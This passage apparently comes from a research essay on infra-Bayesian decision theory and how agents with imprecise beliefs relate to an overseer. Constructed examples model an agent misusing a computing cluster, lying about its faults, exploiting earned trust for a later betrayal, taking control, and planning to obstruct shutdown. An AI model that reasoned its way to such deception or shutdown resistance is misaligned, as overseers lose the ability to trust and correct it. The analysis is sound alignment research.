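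An infra-Bayesian agent can't simply adopt the hypothesis that Omega will predict it correctly, because its model of Omega would have to contain a model of the agent itself. In a workaround Kosoy described to Filan (2021), the agent lets Murphy choose the prediction but assumes that a false prediction would lead to infinite utility. This assumption is odd, but a reliable predictor never provides evidence against it. A false prediction can then never be the worst case, so the agent plans as if Omega will be right.

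Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* replaces the infinite reward with a contradiction. If the agent acts against the prediction that Murphy chose, the model treats that course of events as impossible and deletes its probability. The remaining probabilities can then add up to less than 1, and the missing part counts as zero loss. Murphy wants losses to be high, so he avoids contradictions. With a loss of 0 for winning $1 million and 1 for winning $1,000, the losses are:

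| Agent's policy | Murphy predicts one-boxing | Murphy predicts two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0 | 0 (contradiction) | 0 |
| Two-box | 0 (contradiction) | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore one-boxes. If it plays the game repeatedly and has this law among its hypotheses, it has to learn to one-box to keep its regret low.

The same method works when a false prediction leads to a contradiction only some of the time. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Evidential decision theory recommends paying because an owner who gets the letter and pays has no termites, but paying doesn't affect whether the house has them. A policy of paying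 costs $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for refusing. Gelb shows that the infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as causal decision theory recommends.

### Access that depends on a prediction

In a constructed example, an agent wants access to a powerful computing cluster, and its overseer grants access only if she predicts that the agent won't misuse it. The agent scores 10 for proper use, 13 for misuse and 0 without access. Her prediction is correct with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, whatever the agent's policy.

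| Policy | Chance of access | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Use the cluster properly | 0.6 to 0.9 | 6 to 9 |
| Misuse it | 0.1 to 0.4 | 1.3 to 5.2 |

The trustworthy policy guarantees 6, while the policy that misuses the cluster gets at most 5.2, so an agent that compares whole policies plans to use the cluster properly. This arrangement works even if nobody could ever detect the misuse, unlike an audit, which deters misconduct by punishing it afterwards.

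This result doesn't depend on pessimism. A Bayesian agent that compared whole policies would make the same choice whenever the overseer's accuracy was above 13/23, or about 57%. Occasional misuse doesn't help the agent either. If it misuses the cluster a tenth of the time and the overseer's accuracy is 0.6, it gets access 58% of the time and averages 5.97.

An agent that chooses only after getting access misuses the cluster, because misuse yields 13 and proper use yields 10. The overseer usually foresees this and refuses access, so the agent's expected payoff is at most 5.2. Many ordinary learning agents have the same problem, because they learn a separate value for each action. Aryal and colleagues cite a proof that such agents can settle only on ratifiable policies, which choose only actions that are best given the policy itself. Using the cluster properly isn't ratifiable here, because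 an agent that already has access does better by misusing it.

The infra-Bayesian update avoids this problem because its scale factor λ reflects how likely the agent was to get access under each plan. After the agent gets access, proper use is therefore still worth at least 0.6 × 10 = 6, and misuse at most 0.4 × 13 = 5.2.

The example assumes that the overseer judges trustworthy agents as accurately as untrustworthy ones. Suppose instead that a nervous overseer might refuse up to 95% of trustworthy agents but still lets in between 10% and 40% of those that plan misuse. Proper use now guarantees only 0.5 and misuse guarantees 1.3, so the maximin agent plans to misuse the cluster. As with admitting a fault, the agent chooses good behaviour only if it is reasonably safe for the agent.

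### Predictions that the agent can never refute

So far, the agent has known that the overseer's prediction depends on its policy. If it has to represent this with Gelb's contradictions and the overseer is perfect, Murphy can choose the prediction that a trustworthy agent will misuse the cluster. The overseer then refuses access, so the agent never gets a chance to prove her wrong and no contradiction arises. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* (Diffractor, 2020) describes this as the agent being "mispredicted and then locked out". The worst case is therefore no access under either policy, and the agent has no reason to prefer the trustworthy one.

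Gelb finds the same failure in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the player would take just that box after seeing it full. The infra-Bayesian agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy, so it is indifferent to what it would do with a full one.

These problems violate a condition called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any other policy whose possible outcomes are all consistent with following π* is also optimal. With a perfect overseer, the misusing policy's only possible outcome is refusal. Refusal is also consistent with the trustworthy policy, since an agent without access has nothing to use or misuse. But the misusing policy earns 0 and the trustworthy one earns 10, so the problem isn't pseudocausal.

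Kosoy described pseudocausality to Filan as a fairness condition. Under this condition, the environment may punish an agent for what it would do in other circumstances, but only if those circumstances have some chance of arising. Gelb gives a theorem that, when the condition holds, policies that are optimal under the law become optimal for the real problem as the agent gives more weight to the distant future.

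An overseer who sometimes makes mistakes satisfies the condition. Suppose her accuracy is known to be 0.9, and payoffs are converted to losses, with 0 for misuse and 1 for no access. If Murphy falsely predicts misuse, there is a 10% chance that the agent gets access anyway and contradicts the prediction by using the cluster properly. The trustworthy policy therefore has a worst-case loss of 0.9 in a single round. The misusing policy has the same worst-case loss, because a correct prediction shuts it out 90% of the time. Over two rounds, false predictions in both go uncontradicted with probability 0.81, so the trustworthy policy's worst-case average loss falls to 0.81, while the misusing policy's stays at 0.9. Over many rounds, repeated false predictions are almost certain to be contradicted, so the trustworthy policy's guaranteed payoff approaches 9 per round.

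A perfect overseer therefore gives an infra-Bayesian agent that learns in this way a weaker incentive than a fallible one does. A very accurate overseer could make up for this by sometimes giving access at random, in a setting where misuse would do little harm. Kosoy suggested two other remedies but called both "a little hacky". The agent could add some randomness to its own actions, or the theory could give an infinitely small probability to situations that look impossible.

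According to *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, a finite reward for a false prediction may not be enough to rule out false predictions about situations that are very unlikely or far in the future. Suppose the overseer bases access on what she thinks the agent would do in an emergency that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising each round. A false prediction has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of lasting 1,000 rounds without being refuted. Yet a rare emergency may be when she most needs the agent to be trustworthy.

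The theory also excludes a predictor who rewards the agent now only if it will behave well forever. To prove that a best policy exists, Diffractor requires that changes to the agent's policy in the very distant future have little effect on the present. The theory does allow an overseer who looks 100 rounds ahead. If she were accurate enough and the agent knew it, the agent could lose 100 rounds of access, worth 10 each, by planning to misuse the cluster once for a possible gain of 3.

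### What Murphy knows and what the overseer knows

Murphy knows about every planned betrayal, but this knowledge harms the agent only if a law allows him to act on it. In another constructed example, an agent works for ten rounds with the same payoffs as before. It can use the cluster properly in all ten rounds, or use it properly for nine and misuse it in the tenth.

| What the law says about the overseer | Worst case if always proper | Worst case if it misuses the last round |
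|---|---|---|
| She gives access until she sees misuse | 100 | 103 |
| She may do anything | 0 | 0 |
| She predicts the whole plan with accuracy 0.6 to 0.9, then gives access for all ten rounds or none | 60 | 10.3 |

Under the first law, the agent defects in the last round. Murphy knew from the start that it would, but the law doesn't let the overseer act on that knowledge. Under the second law, Murphy can make the overseer refuse access regardless of what the agent plans, so the law doesn't affect the agent's choice. Only the third law makes the agent behave as if someone could see its plans.

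The agent doesn't have to be sure of the third law to behave properly. If its prior is divided between the first law and the third, a weight above about 6% on the third is enough, because the agent would gain so little from misuse. But the hopeful argument is weakest where defection would be most dangerous. If misusing the last round were worth 500, perhaps because the agent could then take permanent control of the cluster, the third law would need a weight above 99.8%.

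Murphy also doesn't penalize dishonesty as such. He chooses whatever lowers the agent's payoff, and the agent adapts to whatever the overseer rewards. If a corrupt overseer gave access only to agents that she expected to hide failures from an outside inspector, the agent would plan to hide its failures.

An agent can benefit when its overseer can predict that it will resist her. Suppose she will shut down a project only if she predicts that the agent will hand it over without resisting. The project is worth 10 to the agent if it continues, 2 if the agent hands it over and 0 if the agent obstructs the shutdown. If the agent plans to hand the project over, she shuts it down and the agent gets 2, but if the agent plans to obstruct, she lets the project continue and the agent gets 10. The agent therefore plans to obstruct, and it never has to carry out the plan.

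The shutdown problem is pseudocausal even if the overseer is perfect. If Murphy predicted cooperation, the shutdown would begin, and an agent that planned to resist would obstruct it and make the prediction wrong. Gelb analyses a similar case with transparent boxes, in which Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the player will take both on seeing it empty. The agent plans to take only the second box even if it is empty, which would mean giving up $1,000, so it never sees the box empty. With a perfect predictor, the theory can therefore reliably lead an agent to plan resistance in the shutdown case, but not proper use in the access case.

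### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues built their agent for problems with a small number of outcomes. Its beliefs are a finite list of distributions, each with a scale and an offset as in the infra-Bayesian update. The list contains only the extreme points of the full set, which are enough to find the worst case. The agent represents ordinary uncertainty by averaging sets of distributions with weights, and Knightian uncertainty by pooling the sets without weights. It can nest these two operations in any order.

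At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a preset list, including policies that randomise. It selects the best one, draws an action from it and updates its beliefs. The program passes both the policy and the action to the environment, so the environment can contain a predictor.

As a first check, the researchers gave the agent a single distribution, so it had no Knightian uncertainty. In four tests with two slot machines, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent.

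In the test where an unknown mechanism kept resetting the odds of two machines, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the second machine. At worst, this earns an average of 0.3 less per play than choosing the first, when the first pays out with probability 0.7 and the second with 0.4. A Bayesian agent convinced that the first machine is better could earn an average of 0.5 less per play than it would by choosing the second, if the probabilities are really 0.3 and 0.8. But each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, so the experiment shows an advantage only over badly chosen priors.

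The Newcomb experiment used $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor read the agent's policy and had an accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. One-boxing earns 10a on average and two-boxing earns 10(1 − a) + 1, so one-boxing is better when a is above 0.55. The agent consistently chose the better policy on each side of this threshold, and its average reward over 1,000 episodes matched the best possible.

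This result is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way the prediction depended on its policy. The agent had nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty about the predictor. The experiment confirms that an agent that compares whole policies will one-box, but a Bayesian agent that compared whole policies would have one-boxed too. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn to one-box from experience, as Gelb's theory predicts.

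The agent did have to learn in the experiment with traps. Some of the Bayesian agents always chose the action with the highest expected value. Others used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true. Thompson sampling barely helped when the prior badly underestimated the danger, and 64.5% of runs still had a catastrophe. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent also did much better in its unluckiest runs, with a regret of 144 at the 95th percentile, against 960 for the misinformed Bayesian agent without Thompson sampling. When only 1% were risky, it did worse by the same measure, with a regret of 40 against 4.8 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

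Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their program handles only small sets of hypotheses and that its regret still grows in proportion to time. The most important limit for the question of later defection is that the program can't yet plan over several steps. The agent's behavior in one round doesn't affect the slot machines and boxes in later rounds, so the agent can't earn an overseer's trust and then exploit it.

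## Whether an agent with imprecise beliefs can learn to trust its overseer

An agent that plans for the worst trusts its overseer only as much as its worst-case beliefs about her allow. Suppose she can either forgive or punish a fault the agent admits. The agent's trust in her is then the lowest probability of forgiveness in its credal set, and evidence builds trust by raising that lower bound. An agent that puts the probability between 0.2 and 0.9 trusts her less than one that puts it between 0.5 and 0.6, even though the first range also allows for a much kinder overseer. Trust in this sense covers one kind of conduct at a time, so an agent may be confident that she forgives admissions and have no idea how she would react to a request for more computing power.

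In the audit example, lying was worth at least 1 to the agent and an admission was worth at least 4 − 10q̄, where q̄ is the highest probability of punishment the agent allows for. The agent is therefore honest only if q̄ is below 0.3, which means its trust is above 0.7. An agent that knows nothing about the overseer starts with trust of 0.

### Evidence that leaves the range alone or widens it

A credal set that leaves nothing out is the obvious way to represent complete ignorance, but no amount of evidence can narrow it, a problem that philosophers call inertia. Suppose that for every rate of punishment between 0 and 1, the set has a member that is certain of that rate. The agent sees a hundred forgiven admissions and applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. The member that is certain of a 99% rate remains certain of it and treats the hundred forgiven admissions as luck. The evidence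 can't rule this member out, because the member gave the run a tiny but positive probability. The agent can't count it as less credible either, because a credal set doesn't weight its members. The set also has members that aren't certain of any rate and do learn, but the members certain of rates near 1 keep the lower bound, and therefore the agent's trust, at 0 forever.

Evidence can also widen the range of probabilities, which is called dilation. In a constructed example, the overseer picks a reviewer at random from a panel of five, four who forgive admissions and one who punishes them. The probability of punishment is exactly 0.2, so an admission is worth 2 and the agent is honest. The agent then reads a note saying only that the chosen reviewer agrees with the director about admissions. It knows nothing about the director's opinion, which had no influence on the draw. The reviewer will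 now punish an admission only if the director favours punishment, so the probability of punishment runs from 0 to 1 and the agent lies. A note saying that the reviewer disagrees with the director would have had the same effect, so the agent can foresee that it will stop trusting the overseer after reading the note, whichever of the two it is.

Bradley's *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making* defends sets of probabilities against the objection from dilation, and argues more generally that under severe uncertainty, rationality may rule out some options without determining a best one. That position is reasonable for someone who can suspend judgement, but the agent with a fault to report has to submit one report or the other.

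### Five forgiven admissions

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way around inertia in 1996, the imprecise Dirichlet model, which limits how stubborn the members of the set can be. Each member behaves as if it had already seen a fixed number of imaginary responses, here 2. The members differ only in what share of those imaginary responses were punishments. After n real admissions, of which the overseer punished m, the probability that she punishes the next one lies between

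m / (n + 2) and (m + 2) / (n + 2)

If she has forgiven every admission, the upper probability is 2/(n + 2). With the payoffs of the audit example, this gives:

| Forgiven admissions | Highest probability of punishment | Worst case of admitting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | Lie |
| 1 | 0.67 | −2.67 | Lie |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Lie |
| 5 | 0.29 | 1.14 | Admit |
| 20 | 0.09 | 3.09 | Admit |

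Five forgiven admissions are enough to make the agent honest. This threshold depends on the number of imaginary responses, which the designer chooses. With one imaginary response, the agent needs three forgiven admissions, and with ten it needs 24.

An agent in the first row lies, so it makes no admissions, n stays at 0, and it keeps lying. Because it never admits anything, it can't tell an overseer who would forgive everything from a vindictive one, and its distrust persists. Planning further ahead doesn't help. At the pessimistic end of the set, the overseer is almost certain to punish the first admission, so the agent expects a near-certain loss from making one and almost no chance of learning that the overseer is forgiving.

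Trust gained in this way is also easy to lose. If the overseer forgives five admissions and punishes the sixth, the upper probability rises to 3/8 and the agent returns to lying. Three more forgiven admissions would lower it to 3/11, which is low enough for honesty, but the agent has stopped making admissions. An overseer who punishes only one admission in twenty could therefore make an agent that had begun to trust her go back to lying permanently.

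She can prevent this by making the first admissions safe. If she credibly promises that even a punishment will leave the agent with more than 1, the agent admits its faults from the start and collects the evidence. It would also work to have a mentor make the early reports on the agent's behalf, or to show the agent how the overseer has treated other systems, if the agent accepts that she will treat it the same way.

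That last condition applies to the whole calculation, which assumes that her past responses are representative of her future ones. Bradley uses dice to make the general point. Someone who assumes the dice are fair faces known odds, while someone who doesn't faces a deeper uncertainty about the same dice. Walley's model assumes a stable overseer. If an overseer forgave small faults to encourage the agent to confess a large one, her responses would fit the model well until the agent confessed the large one.

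### Learning a law about the overseer

An infra-Bayesian agent can learn to trust the overseer even if her behaviour isn't stable, by learning a law that constrains her, such as that she punishes at most 10% of admissions. Within that limit, Murphy can vary her behaviour from day to day in any way. A single law that leaves her responses entirely open has the same inertia as the all-inclusive credal set, but the agent can still learn by moving between laws.

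Suppose the agent expects to find 1,000 faults, with the payoffs of the audit example. Under the first law, the overseer forgives every admission. Under the second, she may respond in any way she likes. The agent compares two plans by their worst total payoffs:

| Plan | She forgives every admission | She may do anything |
|---|---|---|
| Always lie | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Admit faults until she punishes one, then lie | 4,000 | 993 |

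Under the second law, the worst case for the honest plan is that the agent is punished for its first admission and loses 7. If the first law has weight w, the honest plan is better when 3,007w is above 7, so a weight of about a quarter of one percent is enough. The agent tries honesty because it would lose little from one punishment compared with what it would gain from a thousand rounds of being forgiven. If a single law covered both possibilities, the agent would lie every time.

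An agent can learn any list of laws under which the range of outcomes depends only on its latest action. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) proves this by giving a strategy the agent can follow. The agent usually takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, but it never stops trying the others, though it does so more and more rarely. If the true law limits the average loss from admissions, the agent will eventually see this in its record of admissions. It then does at least that well, either by admitting its faults or by taking another action, such as lying, for which Murphy has allowed an even lower average loss.

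This guarantee concerns the agent's payoff and doesn't imply that the agent will learn to trust its overseer or be honest with her. Suppose the overseer forgives every admission but her audits catch only 5% of lies, so an admission is worth 4 to the agent and a lie is worth 9. An agent that always lies has no regret, even if it never learns how forgiving she is.

The agent also can never refute the law that the overseer may do anything, since whatever she does is consistent with it. If she punishes at most 10% of admissions, a law that she punishes at most half of them is also true. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* points out that an agent with low regret against all its laws will do about as well as the most favourable true law guarantees. In the audit example, the 10% law guarantees 3 per fault, while the looser law guarantees only 1, which the agent gets by lying. An agent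 that has learned both laws must average at least about 3.

Murphy also reads the agent's plan in advance, so he may cooperate for a long time to prepare a larger betrayal. Suppose the agent can give the overseer its complete records along with each admission. This adds 2 to its payoff if she uses them well, but if she misuses them, the agent gets −300 for that round and goes back to lying. An agent that plans to share its records after 20 forgiven admissions has a worst case of 80 − 300 + 979 = 759 under the second law, because Murphy will have the overseer forgive all 20 and then misuse the records. The agent expects those 20 forgiven admissions under both laws, so they are no evidence for the first.

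After 98 forgiven admissions, however, the agent has gained 98 × 3 = 294 more than it would have by lying, so a betrayal would leave it no worse off than a punishment for its first admission. Sharing the records from that point doesn't lower its worst case of 993, and adds 1,804 if the overseer is trustworthy. After 20 admissions, the agent would share them only if the first law had a weight above 60%. Her good behaviour builds trust here because the agent has already gained so much from it that Murphy would achieve nothing by faking it.

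### The hot stove

Matolcsi finds this kind of learning unsatisfactory and gives the example of an agent that has often burned its hand on a hot stove. Rain and a stubbed toe don't surprise this agent, because it expects the worst from everything it has no law about. When the rain stops and the agent finds a coin, it is doing better than its laws can explain, and the guarantee then allows it to touch the stove again. This is because the guarantee only sets a minimum for the agent's total payoff, and unexplained good luck can offset the loss from a burned hand.

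A generous overseer may put an agent in the same position. If she gives it more help than it would expect under any of its laws, it can start telling lies that leave it worse off and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee therefore restricts an agent less under an unexpectedly generous overseer than under a harsh one.

Kosoy first replied that touching the stove is exploration, which every learner needs, and that early chemists must also have looked foolish. Matolcsi answered that the agent had already explored the stove thoroughly, and that a change in the weather shouldn't undo what it had learned. Kosoy then granted that low regret doesn't rule out the behaviour, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made this worthwhile. Kosoy next tried a stronger requirement, that the agent's policy approach one that stays optimal when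 a little noise is added to the law. This failed because two laws can both be true even when no policy is optimal for both. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

Kosoy is probably right about natural algorithms. But a regret bound isn't enough to prove that an agent will stay honest, so Matolcsi's objection holds on that point.

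One might try to repair the theory with laws that limit how bad the unexplained part of the world is on average, so that good luck would no longer be a surprise. Matolcsi asks what period the average should cover. If it is a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer good and bad spells will break every such law. If it is the agent's whole life, the agent may be unable to test the law in time. For example, a law might say that the stove burns people for the first half of their lives and then turns things to gold. To test it, an agent would have to keep getting burned for half its life. A law under which an overseer punishes honesty for half the agent's career and then rewards it lavishly would be just as hard to test.

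The same kind of reasoning can also make an agent too trusting. Matolcsi describes an agent that receives messages in Morse code promising a large reward if it keeps taking a costly action until a certain date. The date passes without a reward, and a new message apologises and promises an even larger one. The agent reasons that a Murphy with enough control to write such messages would have hurt it instead, unless a law forced him to write them and keep his word. With a sufficiently odd prior, the agent obeys for a large part of its life. A prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but nobody has proved that it does.

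### Irreversible punishments and the speed of learning

All these results exclude traps. Suppose punishment means a permanent shutdown, which leaves the agent with 0 in that round and every later one. Admitting faults until the overseer punishes one is then worth 0 if she may do anything, and the agent tries this plan only if the forgiving law has a weight above 25%. This threshold stays the same however many faults lie ahead, whereas without the trap it shrinks as the relationship gets longer. No policy has low regret against both a law under which the first admission brings a permanent shutdown and a law under which the first lie does. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when its world may contain traps. An overseer who wants the agent to learn about her should therefore avoid irreversible penalties early on.

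*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) shows how quickly an agent can learn where there are no traps. The agent chooses repeatedly among actions, each of which has an unknown credal set of outcomes. For roughly linear laws, total regret over N rounds grows no faster than about √N, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces the bound on the average shortfall per round to about a tenth. In one example, a city sets its traffic lights without knowing how drivers will divide themselves between the beach and the cinema. The city can learn the average total number of these trips, although the split stays unpredictable. An agent might similarly learn how many hours an overseer spends on checks without being able to predict what she will check.

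In Kosoy's setting, no state carries over from one round to the next. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* allows tasks of several steps, if each task starts afresh, and gets a similar √T bound for T tasks. One of its motivating examples is a household robot that can predict objects fairly well but can describe the people around it only by sets of probabilities. Those people may react to anything the robot did in earlier tasks, as long as their behavior stays within those sets. They may even hold a grudge, but the sets must be wide enough to allow for it from the beginning, and wider sets give the robot a weaker guarantee.

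The same paper also addresses excessive trust. Suppose that under a correct law, an action earns at least 0.7, the action really earns 0.8, and the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the law but too optimistic. The proposed learning method works like a betting market in which each law has a bettor who profits when the forecasts violate it. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the forecasts overstate the reward. The bettors' total wealth never changes, so none of them can keep winning, and the forecasts can't stay badly wrong or badly overoptimistic for long.

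The method needs too much computation to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a reasonably fast algorithm for a special case, with regret that also grows at about √T. The paper shows that several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists for them.

Their simplest learner takes the opposite attitude to the agent that starts with trust of 0. It keeps a guess about which average outcomes are possible after each action. The guess allows no outcomes at first, and the learner widens it only when it sees results that don't fit. If the guess allows no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the best worst case under the guess. Because the guess tends to be too narrow, the learner tries new actions whose dangers it underestimates. Faced with an overseer,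 it would admit a fault early on and start to fear punishment only after seeing some. This avoids self-confirming distrust, but it would be reckless if the first punishment might be a permanent shutdown.

Kosoy and Pathak also note that the learner may never discover everything the adversary could do. The learner can't detect options the adversary never uses, and it loses nothing by missing them. So an agent could achieve low regret over years of routine work without any basis for trusting its overseer in an emergency that has never come up.

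### Whether a pessimist wants to know more

The regret bounds assume that the agent can calculate its reward from what it observes. An agent whose reward is defined by what its user wants may be unable to do this, which again raises Dearnaley's question of whether a pessimistic agent would see any point in learning about human values.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding, essentially because it can still do whatever it would have done without the evidence. Free evidence also can't lower the guaranteed payoff of a maximin agent that chooses its complete plan in advance, since one available plan is to ignore it, and it often raises that payoff. In the earlier example with two readings of the user's wishes, the right plan is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so a random choice guarantees an expected 5, while a free, truthful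 answer from the user guarantees 10.

Dearnaley's pessimist is right to see no point in asking if the answer wouldn't improve the worst case. This can happen when one reading of the user's wishes is almost impossible to satisfy and a safe compromise already does as well as possible under that reading. Asking is also pointless if the agent doesn't trust the answer. If the user's answers are correct with probability at least r, following them guarantees 10r, which beats a random choice only when r is above one half. An agent that can't rule out that its user always misreports her wishes therefore gains nothing by asking her, even if her answers are in fact excellent.

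Some agents with imprecise beliefs would give up some value to avoid free information. In the reviewer example, the agent's position is worth 2 before it reads the note. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately, it will lie whichever version of the note it reads, and lying is worth 1. An agent that foresees this would give up as much as 1 to avoid reading the note.

The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have this problem, because when it updates, it still counts what its plan would have earned if the note had said the opposite. Suppose it planned to admit the fault whatever the note said, and the note says that the reviewer and the director agree. If the director favours punishment, this note had a probability of 0.2, and admitting is worth 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 4 = 2. If the director favours forgiveness, the note had a probability of 0.8, and admitting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6),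 also 2. Lying after this note would be worth 3.4 in the first case but −0.4 in the second. Lying therefore has the lower worst case, so the agent stays honest and has no reason to avoid the note.

### Alarms and false alarms

A trusting agent also needs a way to notice when its partner stops behaving as expected. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary Bayesian agents an alarm for this purpose and tested it in a bargaining game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of a sum of money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The receiver believes that the sender either makes offers at random or follows a simple rule, but some senders can predict how the receiver will reason. Such a sender opens with a generous offer to pass as random. The receiver concludes that rejecting offers can't influence the sender, so it then accepts very low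 ones. These senders kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

The alarm lets the receiver notice that something is wrong without understanding what. For each kind of sender it knows about, the receiver checks whether the pattern of offers is typical and whether its own total earnings are in the expected range. It permanently rules out any kind that fails either check. Once it has ruled out every kind, it rejects all further offers, even though this hurts it too. In a zero-sum game, it switches to maximin play instead. In the simulations Alon and colleagues show, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%, partly because shrewd senders changed their behaviour to avoid triggering it.

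The alarm worked much less well when the sender really was random. The receiver's chance of wrongly breaking off the game ranged from somewhat under one half to almost 1, depending on the settings. Even with tolerant settings, its average earnings per round fell from an expected 0.5 to about 0.4. Because the receiver never reconsiders, the chance that it has wrongly broken off grows with each round. With a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 5% per round, it would have a 46% chance of breaking off with an honest sender within 12 rounds. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how well the sender's behaviour fits the receiver's expectations, which would make the response less drastic.

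Unusual generosity also sets off the alarm, because it pushes the receiver's earnings above the expected range. The designer could switch this feature off, but Alon and colleagues point out that unexpected kindness may be the start of a trap, as in Hansel and Gretel. An overseer who suddenly became more lenient might therefore trigger defensive behaviour in such an agent.

Reasoning more deeply about other people doesn't necessarily help. In simulations of the same game, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, found that receivers who expected sophisticated partners mistook simple, sincere senders for schemers and lost money as a result. They compare this to feeling deliberately insulted when a friend doesn't wave back, though the friend may not have seen the wave. The error occurred only when the receiver believed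 that the sender's actions were intentional, so it would help if an agent could consider that its overseer may merely be inconsistent. But the shrewd senders in the 2026 experiment succeeded by posing as random, so a dishonest overseer could exploit an agent that readily excuses odd behaviour as noise.

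## Telling the human user apart from the adversary

Murphy controls whatever a worst-case agent's model of a person leaves unspecified, so the agent's behaviour depends heavily on how it models her. A designer can represent a human as part of what Murphy controls, as a process that follows a law the agent has learned, as a player with her own goals, or as the person whose goals the agent exists to serve.

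### One request for help

In a constructed example, a scientist asks an agent to lend her the laboratory's computers overnight so that she can finish an analysis. The agent has its own work to run on them. In the morning she can repair a fault in the agent's software, which would take her some time. Each cell gives the agent's payoff first, then hers.

| | She repairs the fault | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
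| The agent lends the computers | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| The agent refuses | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

The agent's answer depends on how it represents her:

| Representation | Worst case of lending | Worst case of refusing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of what Murphy controls | 0 | 4 | Refuses |
| Bound by a law that she repairs the fault at least 90% of the time after a loan | 6.3 | 4 | Lends |
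| A player with her own goals | 7, if she agrees to an exchange | 4 | Lends in return for the repair |
| The source of the agent's goals | 7 | 0 | Lends and asks for nothing |

The refusal in the top row would be right if the scientist were an opponent. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that infra-Bayesian agents can handle two-player zero-sum games by each treating the other as Murphy. But the scientist and the agent both prefer an exchange to a refusal, so their game isn't zero-sum.

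An agent that knows only a law about the user's behavior treats her much like a machine that usually works. Suppose it learned instead that she repairs the fault at least 90% of the time, whatever it does. Refusing would then guarantee an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the agent would turn down every request and rely on her to repair the fault anyway.

In the bottom row, the agent has the same payoffs as the user, so it would rather she skipped the repair. It behaves best of the four, but only because, in the example, it already knows who its user is and what she wants.

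### What two hagglers settle on

Hanna Gabor's *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), which develops an idea of Kosoy's, describes how agents with different goals might reach an exchange. Each player has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others may behave. It discards those its experience contradicts, then picks out the remaining ones under which it can expect the highest payoff. It draws one of these at random according to its prior and follows the best policy for that hypothesis until its experience contradicts it.

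Each hypothesis lists the moves the other players might make in each situation, without probabilities, so a single unlisted move refutes it. Each player's set of hypotheses also includes one that allows any move by the others. No move can refute that hypothesis, so the player always has one to act on.

Suppose the scientist makes the same request every night and haggles as the agent does. The agent first tries the hypothesis under which it would get 10, so it refuses to lend and expects her to repair the fault anyway. She expects to get the computers without repairing anything. Both get 4 and lower their demands. The agent might next expect her to repair the fault every morning while it lends on alternate nights, which would average 8.5. If she also wants 8.5, no schedule satisfies both. Once each demands only 7, a loan every night and a repair every morning satisfy both.

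The player that is slower to lower its demands gets better terms. If the scientist has more ambitious hypotheses on her list, the two might settle on an exchange four nights out of five and a free loan on the fifth, which averages 7.6 for her and 5.6 for the agent. If their lists differ too much, one of them may fall back on the hypothesis that the other can do anything, and they probably end up with 4 each.

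Besides making compatible demands, the players have to start cooperating at the same moment. Gabor gives them "password" hypotheses, under which the other player adopts a fixed pattern once the agent has made a particular sequence of moves. If two players finish their passwords together and in step, each sees what it expected and carries on. Gabor expects this to happen before the players run out of passwords, as long as there are enough of different lengths.

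Gabor conjectures that either two players will reach a nearly Pareto-efficient outcome, where neither could do noticeably better without the other doing worse, or one will get only what it could have guaranteed by itself while the other makes its best response to that. Nobody has proved this. The argument also assumes that both players use the same type of algorithm, but a human does not use that type of algorithm.

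Gabor proves that in the long run a haggling agent gets at least what any true hypothesis on its list guarantees, even if its partner is human. So if the scientist repairs the fault exactly when the agent has lent her the computers, and this pattern is on the list, the agent eventually averages at least 7. The agent needs to know its own payoffs but not what she wants.

Like other infra-Bayesian learning guarantees, this one assumes the environment has no traps. Someone who never forgives a refusal is a trap, and a haggling agent is likely to begin by refusing because it tries the most profitable hypothesis first. The agent is therefore a poor choice for dealing with an overseer whose trust is hard to win back.

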